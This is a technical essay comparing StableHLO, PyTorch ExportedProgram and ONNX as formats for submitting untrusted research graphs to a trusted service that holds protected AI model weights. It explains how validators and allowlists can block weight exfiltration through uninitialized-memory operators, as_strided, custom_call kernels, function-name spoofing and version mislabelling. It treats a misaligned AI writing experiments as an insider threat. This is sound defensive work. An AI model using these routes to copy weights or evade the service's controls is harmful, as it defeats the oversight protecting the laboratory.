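# Choosing an intermediate representation for running untrusted machine-learning workloads on protected weights: StableHLO, ExportedProgram and ONNX

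## The setting and the three formats

A trained AI model consists of a program that describes its layers and the weights, which are the numbers that training produced and that the layers multiply and add. The program is small, and many engineers in a laboratory know it. The weights are the expensive part. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the source of the security levels SL1 to SL5, cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and an estimated running cost below half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). A thief who copies the weights avoids the training cost, pays only the running cost, and can use the model without monitoring or restrictions.

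Research still needs the weights. Fine-tuning changes them, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network computes internally, reads the values they produce at each layer. Usually a Python process loads the weights into memory, and the researcher's code can then do anything with them, including write them to disk. RAND noted that popular software for debugging and interpretability gives this kind of full access. A tampered library, a stolen account or a hostile AI system that writes the experiment is then enough to leak the weights.

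Encryption reduces the exposure but does not remove it. Anthropic points out in a paper on confidential inference (running a model while hiding its weights and its users' data from the host) that the arithmetic needs direct access to both weights and inputs. Some component therefore has to hold the weights in plaintext. A designer can choose how much code that component contains and who writes it. The trusted code base is all the code whose failure could expose the weights.

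A trusted service that holds the weights can keep research code out by accepting only a description of a computation. Machine-learning compilers already work from such descriptions. An intermediate representation (IR) is a form of a program between the source code a person writes and the machine code a chip runs. The IRs relevant here express a program as a computation graph, in which the outputs of each operation on tensors (arrays of numbers) feed later operations. The boundary format is the IR and file format in which untrusted code submits a graph to the trusted service.

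### One job, from research code to output

A researcher might want the output of a single layer, y = relu(xW + b). The input x is a row of numbers, W is a matrix of weights, b is a row of weights, and relu replaces every negative number with zero.

The researcher's program runs on a machine that holds no weights. It builds the graph from the names and shapes of W and b, without their values. If the software needs values for tracing, random ones of the right shape are enough. The program may run any Python code, because only the finished file crosses the boundary.

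The file goes to the validator, the trusted program that parses a submitted graph and accepts or refuses it before compilation. Each step in the graph is an operator, a named operation such as matrix multiplication, with defined inputs, outputs and attributes (fixed settings, such as the axis along which to join two tensors). The operators that an IR defines at a given version form its operator set, or opset. The validator uses a separate operator allowlist, which lists the operators the service accepts and their permitted versions, types and attributes. It refuses everything else. In particular, it has to handle custom operations, which a graph names but the IR's specification does not define, so their meaning depends on code installed at the receiver. The validator also checks that W and b refer to tensors this researcher may use.

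A trusted compiler then turns the accepted graph into machine code, the service binds the real weights to the names, and an accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) runs the result. The researcher receives the value of y through a channel that limits how much data can leave.

It is safest to assume that the attacker wrote the research code. The attacker then controls every byte of the submitted file, including constants, names and debugging metadata, as well as the ordinary inputs. The attacker also sees whatever comes back, perhaps including error messages and running times, and can submit another graph in response, thousands of times. The attacker does not control the validator, allowlist, compiler, accelerator firmware or output limiter.

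To protect the weights, the system must prevent a malformed file from taking over the validator and an accepted graph from taking over the compiler. The compiler is part of the trusted code base because it processes a structure that the attacker chose. The machine code must also do exactly what the graph specifies. Even correct execution can leak the weights, because a graph can return W unchanged, and less obvious composition attacks leak data through operations that are each permitted. The system must therefore also restrict the kind or volume of data that reaches the output.

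This arrangement falls between two interfaces that RAND recommended for SL3. The first offers only functions that a security team has certified as hard to abuse, such as a forward pass that takes input vectors and returns the final layer's results. A function that reads one weight by index does not qualify, because a caller can go through every index. Nor does a function that runs the model with an arbitrary loss function and returns the loss. A researcher can write both of these functions in a general graph format. The second interface allows arbitrary code beside the weights but caps total output, for example at less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year.

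The cap has to cover all accounts together. RAND also suggested a quota of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. An attacker who controlled every account could take 50 GB a month. RAND advises assuming that 4 bits per weight are enough for a useful copy, so a 1 TB model stored at 16 bits per weight could be reduced to 250 GB and taken in five months. The 1 percent ceiling, applied to all accounts together, would limit the same attacker to 10 GB a year. A shared cap matters most where AI agents write the experiments and one compromised model could control many accounts.

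*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest system in actual use, which dates from November 2026. It ran Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private test prompts inside a secure enclave, a machine whose hardware encrypts memory so that its own operator cannot read it. The model's owner and the evaluator may each hide parts of their code from the other, provided that the hidden parts call only framework methods on an allowlist. Those methods must not access the network, and the ones available to the evaluator must also not leak intellectual property, which is harder to check and for which the paper offers no test. The allowlist applies to calls in source code, not to a serialized graph. In practice, removing Google's proprietary method implementations would have taken too much engineering, so the parties could not inspect or allowlist all of the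 code, and the evaluator accepted the set-up knowing this.

### What the SL5 Standard requires

SL5 is the security level at which a system could plausibly thwart the top-priority operations of the world's most capable cyber institutions. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, version 0.1, March 2026) sets out preliminary controls for reaching that level. Its threat model includes an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It also classifies misaligned AI models as a kind of insider threat, although this version has no mitigations specific to them.

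The standard places all work on protected models in a network with no outside connections, and inside that network it sets apart Weight Enclaves, isolated subnetworks for the systems that touch weights directly. Training, inference, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability all belong there. Its control labels come from a catalogue published by NIST, the US standards agency, and four of them bear on a boundary format:

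- SC-7(21) isolates the enclaves. Each sits in a single facility, and no network links one directly to another.
- CM-7(5) denies execution to all software in an enclave except what the organization has specifically authorized. Code must pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature first, and interactive coding environments are off limits.
- SI-7(15) makes accelerators verify a signature before they execute code. This extends to operator binaries, the compiled pieces that carry out individual operations, and the organization must also prevent composition attacks.
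- SC-7(10) puts a hardware limit on the bandwidth out of an enclave, on the assumption that the model is much larger than the outputs anyone needs.

The standard does not specify an IR. The reason to use one is that these rules are hard to reconcile with the standard's primary use case, a laboratory close to fully automated AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect models to write and run experiments there, and they confine those experiments to environments outside the enclaves. But interpretability experiments need the weights, and each one uses new code. Testing and signing every script would slow this work badly. With a graph format, experiments could enter the enclave as data, and the signed software inside could stay the same.

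SI-7(15) complicates that picture, because compiling a new graph produces new machine code, which must be signed before the accelerator will run it. The service could sign whatever its compiler emits, but the validator and compiler would then have to substitute for the testing that CM-7(5) requires. Or it could assemble each job from operator binaries that the laboratory signed in advance. Jobs would probably run more slowly, because much of the speed gained by compiling comes from merging neighbouring operations. The second option suits a short allowlist. It also comes close to RAND's request for a counterpart to the hardware security module (a device that uses cryptographic keys without ever releasing them) with an interface specialized for machine learning.

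### Where the formats come from

StableHLO descends from XLA, a compiler that Google first built for its TensorFlow framework. XLA's internal IR has a counterpart named MHLO in MLIR, a toolkit for building compilers. According to a comment in the StableHLO source code, in a copy hosted by Google's Fuchsia project, StableHLO began from MHLO and added serialization and versioning. The open-source OpenXLA project maintains StableHLO, and its *StableHLO* overview describes the format as a portability layer that lets any framework that produces StableHLO, such as JAX, TensorFlow or PyTorch, feed any compiler that consumes it.

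ExportedProgram is part of PyTorch, a framework that began at Facebook and has been overseen since 2022 by a foundation under the Linux Foundation. The torch.export function, introduced in 2023, takes a PyTorch model and sample inputs, traces the tensor operations and returns an ExportedProgram, which contains the traced graph and its signature, parameters and metadata. According to PyTorch's *torch.export* (2025) guide, the result contains no Python semantics, so that other environments and languages can load and run it. The graph uses operators from ATen, PyTorch's tensor-operator library, and any custom operators in the model.

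Facebook and Microsoft launched ONNX, the Open Neural Network Exchange, in 2017 to move trained models between frameworks, and the Linux Foundation's AI branch has hosted it since 2019. An ONNX file stores a model in Protocol Buffers, a binary encoding for structured records, and the model's operators come from numbered sets. The format originally covered only inference but later added training. The ONNX specification lets anyone define more operator sets. Each model lists the sets it uses, and an implementation must reject the model if it doesn't support all of them.

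All three projects designed their formats to make programs portable between cooperating parties. None designed its format for a receiver that distrusts the sender, so we can only infer how well each would work as a security boundary from features built for other purposes.

### The same layer in each format

The following program is the layer in StableHLO's text form, with four input numbers and three outputs. OpenXLA's *StableHLO Specification* opens with a program that has nearly the same structure.

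```
func.func @main(%x: tensor<1x4xf32>,
                %W: tensor<4x3xf32>,
                %b: tensor<1x3xf32>) -> tensor<1x3xf32> {
  %0 = "stablehlo.dot"(%x, %W)
       : (tensor<1x4xf32>, tensor<4x3xf32>) -> tensor<1x3xf32>
  %1 = "stablehlo.add"(%0, %b)
       : (tensor<1x3xf32>, tensor<1x3xf32>) -> tensor<1x3xf32>
  %2 = "stablehlo.constant"() {value = dense<0.0> : tensor<1x3xf32>}
       : () -> tensor<1x3xf32>
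  %3 = "stablehlo.maximum"(%1, %2)
       : (tensor<1x3xf32>, tensor<1x3xf32>) -> tensor<1x3xf32>
  "func.return"(%3) : (tensor<1x3xf32>) -> ()
}
```

PyTorch prints an ExportedProgram in a Python-like notation. Without the comments that point back to the source file, the layer becomes:

```
def forward(self, p_linear_weight: "f32[3, 4]",
            p_linear_bias: "f32[3]", x: "f32[1, 4]"):
    linear: "f32[1, 3]" = torch.ops.aten.linear.default(
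        x, p_linear_weight, p_linear_bias)
    relu: "f32[1, 3]" = torch.ops.aten.relu.default(linear)
    return (relu,)

Graph signature:
    p_linear_weight: PARAMETER target='linear.weight'
    p_linear_bias: PARAMETER target='linear.bias'
    x: USER_INPUT
    relu: USER_OUTPUT
```

An ONNX file is binary. Its fields, with the type records shortened, hold this:

```
ir_version: 10
opset_import { domain: ""  version: 21 }
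graph {
  name: "layer"
  input  { name: "x"  type: float[1,4] }
  input  { name: "W"  type: float[4,3] }
  input  { name: "b"  type: float[3] }
  node   { op_type: "MatMul"  input: "x", "W"   output: "xw" }
  node   { op_type: "Add"     input: "xw", "b"  output: "z" }
  node   { op_type: "Relu"    input: "z"        output: "y" }
  output { name: "y"  type: float[1,3] }
}
```

StableHLO passes the weights as function arguments, and only their names and positions distinguish them from x, so the service needs a separate record of which argument receives which weight. ExportedProgram includes that record in its graph signature, where PARAMETER marks a weight and the target gives its name in the original model. The validator still has to check the signature, because the attacker wrote it along with the rest of the file. In the ONNX version, W and b are inputs without values. ONNX files commonly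 store weight values in a separate list of initializers, and when a name appears both there and among the inputs, a runtime may let the caller override the stored value. A validator should refuse any initializer that shares a name with a protected weight.

Every StableHLO line states the types of its inputs and outputs. OpenXLA acknowledges that most of this information is redundant, but a validator can compare the declared types with those the operator's rules imply. PyTorch records a type for each result. The ONNX specification requires types only for the inputs and outputs of the main graph, so a validator may have to infer the types of xw and z.

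The formats differ more in their operators than in their arithmetic. ExportedProgram uses two operators, ONNX three, and StableHLO four, since StableHLO writes relu as a maximum with a constant zero. The ATen operator linear transposes its weight matrix before multiplying, which explains the shape [3, 4], but the printed graph doesn't show the transpose, so a reviewer has to know the operator's definition. An ATen name has three parts (library, operator and variant), and an allowlist has to match all of them. The meaning of the ONNX name MatMul depends on the domain and version under opset_import. Custom operations appear as a custom_call in StableHLO, a library other than aten in ExportedProgram, or an unfamiliar domain in ONNX.

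### Four criteria for a defender

Operator-set size comes first because every operator on the allowlist must be reviewed. Someone has to read its definition, decide which attributes are safe, and trust the compiler code behind it. A small set reduces that work but produces longer graphs, which make it harder for a reviewer to recognize what a computation is for.

Version guarantees matter because reviewers add an operator to the allowlist based on what it does. If a later release changes the operator's behaviour but keeps its name, the allowlist will permit behaviour that nobody reviewed. The two sides of the boundary will also end up on different versions, since researchers can upgrade their tools freely while enclave software must first be tested and signed. The service therefore needs forward compatibility (old software can read new files) at least as much as backward compatibility (new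 software can read old files).

Serialization matters because the parser is the first trusted code to handle the attacker's bytes, and it runs before any allowlist applies. An encoding that can embed executable objects or point to other files gives the parser more ways to fail. Security also depends on which software can read the format. RAND judged that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict security review because of their many dependencies. If only such a platform can load a file correctly, the whole platform becomes part of the trusted code base.

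A format is easier to validate the more a small program can determine from the file alone: whether each operator is allowed, whether types and shapes agree, and whether any of the graph's meaning is defined by code outside the file. The validator and the compiler must also interpret the file identically. If they don't, an attacker can get one graph approved and have the compiler build another.

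## Operator sets: how many operations each specification defines and what it leaves open

A reviewer building an allowlist starts from about 100 operators for StableHLO and roughly 200 for ONNX. For PyTorch, the reviewer starts from more than 2,000 entries with full ATen, or from 193 with Core ATen, the subset to which PyTorch can reduce an exported graph.

| Operator set | Version | What counts as one operator | Total |
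|---|---|---|---|
| StableHLO | around 1.0 (2024) | an operation in the specification | 98 |
| Core ATen | PyTorch 2.13 | an overload | 193 |
| Core ATen | PyTorch 2.13 | a name, whatever its overloads | 164 |
| Full ATen | PyTorch 2.0 | an overload | more than 2,000 |
| Full ATen | PyTorch 2.0 | a name, whatever its overloads | more than 1,200 |
| ONNX default domain | 2025 releases | a name | about 200 |
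| ONNX ML domain | 2025 releases | a name | about 20 |
| ONNX training domain | preview | a name | 4 |

OpenXLA gave the figure of 98 StableHLO operations shortly before it released version 1.0. *StableHLO v1.14.1* is 14 minor versions newer, so the total has probably changed. The Core ATen figures come from counting the operators listed in PyTorch's *IRs* (2022), a documentation page that PyTorch last updated in December 2025. An overload is a variant of an operator that takes different inputs. For example, add.Tensor adds two tensors, and add.Scalar adds a number to a tensor. PyTorch published the full ATen figures as round numbers when it launched version 2.0. The ONNX totals for the default and ML domains are approximate. The ML domain covers methods other than neural networks, such as decision trees, so a laboratory that works on language models can leave it out.

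Most of full ATen never needs to reach the validator, because the researcher can call run_decompositions() before submitting the file. By default, an exported graph uses full ATen and can contain mutations, which overwrite an existing tensor. The example layer in the previous section, for instance, kept PyTorch's linear operator whole, and linear is not in Core ATen. The call rewrites linear as a transpose (permute) and a combined multiplication and addition (addmm). According to PyTorch, it also removes the mutations.

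Membership in Core ATen does not show that an operator is safe, because PyTorch's *Defining the Core ATen Opset* drew its candidates from the operators used by about 10,000 modules in popular GitHub projects. PyTorch also warns that the set will keep growing.

### Why the totals mislead

A reviewer has about the same amount to check for comparisons in all three specifications, but the operator counts differ because each specification groups the operations differently. StableHLO has one compare operator with an attribute that selects among six directions, such as "less than" or "equal". Core ATen has a separate name for each direction and two overloads of each, which makes 12 entries. ONNX has five operators and expresses "not equal" by negating "equal".

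A single StableHLO operation can have many settings and constraints. The general matrix multiplication, dot_general, takes two tensors and 12 settings, and OpenXLA lists 24 constraints on them. Convolution takes 17 settings and has 34 constraints. By contrast, Core ATen's batched matrix multiplication, bmm, takes only two tensors.

Element types multiply the work again, because the same operation can behave differently for each type. StableHLO's add is a logical OR on booleans and ordinary addition on integers, floating-point numbers and complex numbers, with another rule for quantized values (integers that stand for scaled real numbers). OpenXLA's specification lists 30 element types, 15 of them floating-point formats. A laboratory that uses four or five of these types can reject programs that use the others, which also keeps untrusted programs from reaching a lot of rarely used compiler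 code.

ATen's add.Tensor accepts tensors of different types and shapes and implicitly converts and broadcasts them to match. StableHLO's add requires both inputs and the result to have the same type, so the graph must contain any conversion as a separate operation. PyTorch's lower-level operator set, Prims IR, also makes these conversions explicit, but torch.export produces ATen.

Some StableHLO operators take a small function as an input. For example, `reduce` uses a function supplied by the graph to combine the elements along an axis. The validator has to apply the allowlist inside that function as well, or an attacker could hide a forbidden operator there.

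About 40 of the 200 default ONNX operators are functions, which the specification defines as graphs of other operators, so a service that always expands them has about 160 primitives to review. Six StableHLO operators, such as dynamic_reshape and dynamic_pad, duplicate their static versions except that they take sizes or padding as run-time values. An allowlist that requires fixed shapes can drop all six, and the validator can then calculate the memory each step needs, but researchers would have to submit one graph per input length or pad their inputs.

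A StableHLO file can also contain operations that the specification omits. One is dot, which appears in the previous section's example and in the program that opens OpenXLA's specification, but the specification's list of operations includes only dot_general. A validator built strictly from that list would therefore reject the specification's first example. A comment in StableHLO's source code from before version 1.0 describes dot, einsum, broadcast and cross-replica-sum as being phased out of the format, which could still store all four. The problem is easy to fix because the researcher's tools can emit dot_general instead, but the reviewer should build the allowlist from the operator entries and test it on real exported programs.

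### How precisely each project defines its operators

OpenXLA writes most StableHLO constraints as formulas. For concatenate, which joins tensors along one axis, the axis number must be at least zero and less than the number of dimensions. All inputs must have the same size in every other dimension, and the result's size along the axis must equal the sum of the inputs' sizes along it. A small program can check each of these constraints from the file. In its *Type Inference* guidelines, OpenXLA tells developers to treat the specification as the source of truth for the code that verifies operations and infers their shapes.

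OpenXLA also maintains a reference interpreter, a slow implementation that stays close to the specification's text. In an older count by OpenXLA, it ran 91 of the 96 specified operations, all except the Fourier transform, two random-number generators and two quantization operations. By the release of version 1.0, OpenXLA had added the operations with dynamic shapes. A laboratory could run the interpreter and its own compiler on the same small graphs and investigate any difference in the results.

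Some of StableHLO's operator definitions have direct security value. If a graph asks dynamic_slice for a 2×2 block of a 4×4 matrix starting at row −1 and column 3, the operator moves the start to row 0 and column 2 so that the block fits. The gather operator, which collects slices from many positions, adjusts its indices in the same way. If a compiler implements these two operators as specified, the compiled code will never read outside the tensor when it runs them, whatever indices an attacker supplies. ONNX defines an out-of-range index to its Gather operator as an error and leaves the runtime to detect it.

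The specification also has gaps. Undefined behaviour is dangerous here because a compiler may assume that the case never occurs and omit the code that would handle it. OpenXLA leaves the following cases open:

- If a graph sets the attribute indices_are_sorted on gather and the indices are not sorted, the behaviour is undefined. The indices may depend on data, so the validator usually can't check them. It should require the attribute to be false, which may cost some speed.
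- The cholesky operator factorizes a matrix, and its behaviour is undefined unless the matrix is Hermitian and positive-definite. An allowlist should refuse it until someone has reviewed what the installed kernel does with other matrices. Some second-order optimizers would lose an operation that they need, but standard language models would not.
- The specification marks the result of convert as "TBD" when the new type can't represent the value. An arbitrary number is less dangerous than a missing bounds check, and almost every mixed-precision model needs convert, so it probably has to stay on the list.

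ATen's schemas contain much less. The entry for bmm names two input tensors and one output tensor, but doesn't say that the inputs must have three dimensions and matching sizes. PyTorch enforces those rules in code. A validator that checks shapes must either reimplement the rules for each operator or add PyTorch to the trusted code base.

The schemas are also not fully reliable. According to a comment in the PyTorch 2.6 source code, native_batch_norm has a wrong schema. The Core ATen list includes resize_, which modifies a tensor in place, and atan2.out, which writes to a supplied output, although PyTorch describes the set as fully functional, with no such operators. The list also includes _native_batch_norm_legit, which overwrites two of its inputs. An allowlist should therefore rely on the mutation marks in each schema and on the kernel code, not on the set's general description.

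The service should refuse two groups of Core ATen operators, even though ordinary programs use them. The operators `empty.memory_format` and `empty_strided` allocate a tensor without setting its contents, so it may hold whatever an earlier computation left in memory, possibly weights. The researcher's tools can replace them with `full`, which fills the tensor with a chosen value. The `as_strided` operator lets the caller choose the offset and spacing at which to read the memory behind a tensor. If the service packed several weight matrices into one block, a program allowed to use one matrix could read the others. Slices and transposes can replace most legitimate uses of `as_strided`.

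ONNX falls between the other two in how exactly it defines its operators. Each operator's schema lists its inputs, outputs, attributes and permitted types, and prose describes what the operator computes. Functions are defined more exactly, by their expansion into other operators. The ONNX project also publishes a reference evaluator in Python, which a laboratory could use for the same comparisons as StableHLO's interpreter.

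### Operations whose meaning lies outside the specification

StableHLO's open-ended operation is custom_call, for which the graph supplies a target name and a configuration string whose meanings depend on the compiler. OpenXLA calls custom_call's metadata "fairly disorganized", and comments in StableHLO's source describe it as one of the hardest operations to specify. JAX uses custom_call for some linear algebra, for callbacks into Python and for hand-written accelerator kernels. The configuration string can contain the accelerator kernel itself, so a validator that approved the target by name would allow arbitrary accelerator code. On GPUs, XLA also reserves the target CreateBuffer for allocating uninitialized memory, which creates the same risk as ATen's empty.

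A strict allowlist must exclude every custom_call. This mainly restricts users of fast attention kernels and research that needs eigenvalues or similar matrix decompositions. A composite is easier to accept because the file that names the operation also includes its decomposition into other operations, which the service can expand before checking.

The allowlist also has to exclude StableHLO operations that move data outside the graph's declared inputs and outputs. The infeed operation reads from a queue outside the graph, and the status table in Fuchsia's copy of the source also lists its counterpart, outfeed, as well as send and recv. All four would bypass the service's output limiter. Researchers lose little if these are excluded, since the service can supply data through ordinary inputs. OpenXLA acknowledges that real programs also contain attributes the specification does not describe,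 including memory layouts and instructions for splitting tensors across chips. The validator should strip or refuse these attributes unless a reviewer has defined what they may contain.

In PyTorch, anyone can register an operator under a new library name, so a strict allowlist refuses every library except aten. Models that depend on custom GPU kernels, such as those for attention or quantized arithmetic, will then fail until someone rewrites them in standard operators. The validator needs one exception for getitem, a Python function that exported graphs use to select one result from an operator that returns several.

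PyTorch has a separate category of higher-order operators, which take whole graphs as arguments. According to PyTorch's source, they have no overloads, so the usual three-part name match doesn't work on them. Some express control flow, such as cond for a branch and while_loop for a loop, and others wrap user-written kernels. If a laboratory refuses them all, researchers can't use any branch or loop that depends on computed values, such as generating text until the model emits a stop marker. The laboratory could instead admit cond and while_loop by name and check the graphs inside them. StableHLO's equivalents (if, case and while) are ordinary specified operations, so only the graphs inside them need the extra check.

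ONNX leaves its operator set open in two ways. The first is an extra domain, a set of operators under another organization's name. The specification provides for a machine-readable document that defines each operator set, but according to ONNX, no known implementation processes them. In practice, the runtime's code defines the operators. Microsoft's ONNX Runtime, for example, has its own domain with fused attention and quantized multiplication. A strict allowlist accepts only the default domain, at fixed versions, and rejects experimental operators. A model that lists no domains implicitly imports the default one, so the validator has to treat a missing entry as an error.

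Model-local functions are the second opening, because they let the submitted file define a new operator as a graph of existing ones. The validator can read that definition, but ONNX allows a runtime to treat it as a fallback and run a faster kernel with the same name. An attacker could write a harmless definition under the name of an installed kernel that does something else. The attacker could also reuse a standard operator's name, hoping that the validator and the runtime resolve it differently. The service should expand every function, discard the function names, and then check and compile only the expanded graph. Exporters can expand functions before submission, so refusing files that contain them would place little burden on researchers.

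### Scaled dot-product attention in primitives

Attention is the main operation in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. It takes three tensors, the queries Q, keys K and values V, and computes softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V, where d is the length of each query. The product QKᵀ scores every query against every key. Softmax turns each row of scores z into positive weights that add up to one:

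softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ − max z) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ − max z)

Subtracting the maximum leaves the result unchanged and prevents the exponentials from overflowing. The final product averages the values with these weights.

In StableHLO, with types and most attributes left out and d = 64, the computation takes 13 steps:

```
%s0 = dot_general(%Q, %K)          // contract the last axis of each
%c  = constant(0.125)              // 1 / sqrt(64)
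%s  = multiply(%s0, %c)
%lo = constant(-inf)
%m  = reduce(%s, %lo) by maximum   // largest score in each row
%mb = broadcast_in_dim(%m)
%d  = subtract(%s, %mb)
%e  = exponential(%d)
%z  = constant(0)
%t  = reduce(%e, %z) by add        // total of each row
%tb = broadcast_in_dim(%t)
%p  = divide(%e, %tb)
%y  = dot_general(%p, %V)
```

The other two formats have a softmax operator and need fewer steps. For ONNX, the table is based on a graph that receives the scaling constant as a stored value.

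| Part of the computation | StableHLO | Core ATen | ONNX |
|---|---|---|---|
| QKᵀ | dot_general | permute, bmm | Transpose, MatMul |
| Division by √d | constant, multiply | mul.Scalar | Mul |
| Softmax | constant, reduce, maximum, add, broadcast_in_dim, subtract, exponential, divide | _softmax | Softmax |
| Product with V | dot_general | bmm | MatMul |
| Steps | 13 | 5 | 5 |
| Distinct operators | 10 | 4 | 4 |

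ONNX defines Softmax as a function that expands into ReduceMax, Sub, Exp, ReduceSum and Div. Expanding it raises the number of distinct ONNX operators to eight, plus a Constant to specify the axis in recent versions. Full ATen and recent ONNX versions, but not Core ATen, also have a single operator for all of attention.

The ten StableHLO operators add almost nothing to an allowlist, because other layers need them anyway. A language model usually also needs a causal mask, which stops each position from attending to later ones and adds iota, compare and select. The graphs do become long, because a model with 80 layers uses more than 1,000 StableHLO operations for attention alone.

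Speed is the more serious problem. These graphs all include the full matrix of scores as an intermediate result. For an input of 100,000 tokens, the matrix has 10 billion entries, or 20 GB at 16 bits each, for every attention head (one of the parallel copies of the operation in a layer). Fused attention kernels process the matrix in small blocks and never store it whole. If the service refuses custom operations, its trusted compiler has to recognize the attention pattern and substitute such a kernel, or long inputs become impractical.

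### Training and multi-device work

Training needs gradients, which measure how the error changes with each weight. These mostly reduce to the same arithmetic as inference. Take the example layer y = relu(z), where z = xW + b, and let g be the gradient of the error with respect to y. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η is:

h = g where z > 0, and 0 elsewhere

W′ = W − η xᵀh

b′ = b − η h

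StableHLO can express this with compare, select, dot_general, multiply and subtract, plus constants for zero and η. The Adam optimizer, a common choice for large models, adds running averages, square roots and divisions. Training needs no special operators, although StableHLO includes a few, such as batch_norm_grad, which OpenXLA defines fully in terms of simpler operations. The graph takes old weights and data and returns new weights, so the service needs a rule that the new weights go into protected storage and never to the researcher.

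JAX builds the backward pass before it produces StableHLO, so a training step exports like any other function. PyTorch's torch.export starts from a module's forward pass, and its support for also exporting the backward pass is still experimental. The Core ATen operators are sufficient for a training step. The list in PyTorch's documentation has seven backward operators, including those for convolution and layer normalization, and the optimizer can be written with basic arithmetic.

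An ONNX training model has state and three methods, which initialize the weights, perform a training step and run inference. The preview training domain defines four operators, Gradient and three optimizers. A Gradient node specifies only the values to differentiate, and the runtime derives the backward pass. This keeps the submitted graph short but leaves out the backward operations that will run, so the service would have to check the derived graph too. ONNX also permits inference-only software to ignore the training part of a file. If the validator ignored that part but the runtime supported training, the service would let an unchecked graph through. The validator should refuse any file with training information unless it checks that part as thoroughly as the rest.

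The largest models don't fit on one chip, so their programs also need collective operations, which exchange data among chips. StableHLO's *[RFC] Async Ops* (2026) names six: all_gather, all_reduce, all_to_all, collective_broadcast, collective_permute and reduce_scatter. In all_reduce, the chips in a group combine their tensors with a function such as addition, and each receives the result. OpenXLA defines these operations over a numbered grid of processes, and a graph may use only the process numbers in that grid. The service must make sure that the grid contains only the chips assigned to the job. OpenXLA leaves the order of combination in all_reduce to the implementation. Floating-point sums depend on order, so two correct runs can differ slightly, and a comparison with the reference interpreter has to allow for small differences.

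The same proposal was meant to let JAX programmers influence when communication overlaps with computation, which XLA's scheduler sometimes arranges badly. The current specification includes the two resulting operations, async_start and async_done. The body of async_start may contain only one operation, either one of the six collectives or one of three slicing operations. A compiler may also run the body synchronously, so omitting the pair from an allowlist affects only speed.

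Neither Core ATen nor ONNX's default domain includes collectives. PyTorch keeps them in a separate library, which the aten-only rule excludes. A laboratory that chose ExportedProgram or ONNX could add a reviewed set of collectives to the allowlist, or it could accept only single-device graphs and have the trusted compiler split them across chips. The second approach also works for StableHLO and prevents the attacker from controlling communication between chips, but it adds the partitioning code to the trusted code base and gives researchers less control over performance.

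## Version guarantees: what each project promises and how it keeps the promise

OpenXLA promises that new StableHLO software will read files up to five years old, and that software up to two years old will read new files. The second promise is more useful for a service whose software is older than its researchers' tools. ONNX gives each changed operator a new version number, but each runtime's developers decide which versions to support. PyTorch gives no compatibility guarantee for saved ExportedPrograms.

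| | StableHLO | ONNX | ExportedProgram |
|---|---|---|---|
| New software reads old files | for 5 years | depends on the runtime | no guarantee |
| Old software reads new files | for 2 years, if they use no newer features | only if someone exports or converts them to an older operator set | no guarantee |
| Smallest unit with its own version | operator, type or attribute | operator | operator library |

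### StableHLO's windows, from one month to five years

OpenXLA's *StableHLO Compatibility RFC* (2022), approved that December, proposed major releases at least five years apart, with compatibility within each one. Version 0 had much weaker guarantees so that developers could still clean up the format. At first, new software had to read files up to one month old, and OpenXLA extended this to six months in March 2023. Older software had to read files from versions up to one month newer. In an early edition of its compatibility policy, OpenXLA planned to extend both windows to five years with version 1.0.

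On the OpenXLA Discuss mailing list, the team behind TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running models on phones, asked for three years of backward and forward compatibility in StableHLO because Android phones receive about three years of system updates on average. The team then raised the backward figure to five years, since some apps still shipped models more than four years old, and lowered the forward figure to two, which suits products with annual releases. A StableHLO maintainer who supported the proposal had earlier reviewed about three years of changes to MHLO, StableHLO's predecessor, and found none that would have required breaking compatibility. OpenXLA's *What's new in StableHLO v1.0?* announced the five-year and two-year guarantees, and OpenXLA's *StableHLO roadmap* dates that release to the first half of 2024.

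Under OpenXLA's current policy, *StableHLO Compatibility*, the promise covers only portable artifacts, which are files that the project's own library writes through a versioned copy of the operator set. The compatibility windows run between the source-code commits from which the two sides built the library, so a laboratory's testing time counts against them. If testing and signing take six months, the service can run for about 18 months before researchers' newest tools fall outside the forward-compatibility promise. After that, researchers could probably still write files with an older copy of the library.

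### How VHLO carries an operator between versions

The versioned copy is called VHLO, for Versioned StableHLO. Developers may add entries to it but may not change what an existing entry means. OpenXLA's *The VHLO Dialect* illustrates this with an imaginary operator, my_op, which joined StableHLO in version 0.9.0 and gained an attribute named attr in 0.11.0. VHLO then has two entries for it:

```
my_op_v1   valid from 0.9.0  to 0.10.0    takes: operand
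my_op_v2   valid from 0.11.0 to current   takes: operand, attr
```

StableHLO itself keeps only the latest form, so frameworks and compilers never have to handle my_op_v1.

Suppose the service runs version 0.12.0 and a researcher submits a job saved under 0.9.0 that contains my_op_v1. The service's library replaces my_op_v1 with my_op_v2, fills in the value of attr that reproduces the old behaviour, and converts the result to StableHLO's my_op. All this upgrade code runs inside the trusted service.

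If the service is still at 0.10.0 and the researcher's tools are at 0.12.0, the conversion runs the other way. The researcher names 0.10.0 as the target version when saving, and the library on their machine converts my_op to my_op_v2 and then down to my_op_v1. This works only if attr has the value that matches the old behaviour. Version 0.10.0 has no equivalent for any other value, so saving fails and the researcher learns of the problem before submitting anything. The target version also selects a matching version of MLIR's binary encoding, so that the older parser can read the bytes.

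The library can choose a target version by age (at least four weeks old, at least 12 weeks old, or the oldest it supports), but a researcher should specify the service's exact version because an automatic choice may be too new for an enclave updated once a year.

The service can't rely on the failure at the researcher's end, because an attacker can write a file without using the library. Suppose the service runs 0.12.0 but its reviewers approved the operators as of 0.10.0. An attacker could put my_op_v2, with an unreviewed value of attr, into a file labelled 0.10.0. In OpenXLA's source code, each VHLO operator has functions that return the lowest and highest versions supporting it. The validator can use them to refuse any operator whose range excludes the approved version. It has to run this check before the upgrade, because the upgrade gives every my_op an attr. The allowlist could also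 apply to the upgraded program and permit my_op only when attr has the value that reproduces the old behaviour.

VHLO operators have no custom verifiers, according to the 2022 proposal. StableHLO's more detailed checks can run only after conversion, so the upgrade code may have to process a malformed operator before those checks run. A laboratory that keeps this code in its service should test it on malformed files as well as valid ones.

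### StableHLO's tests and exclusions

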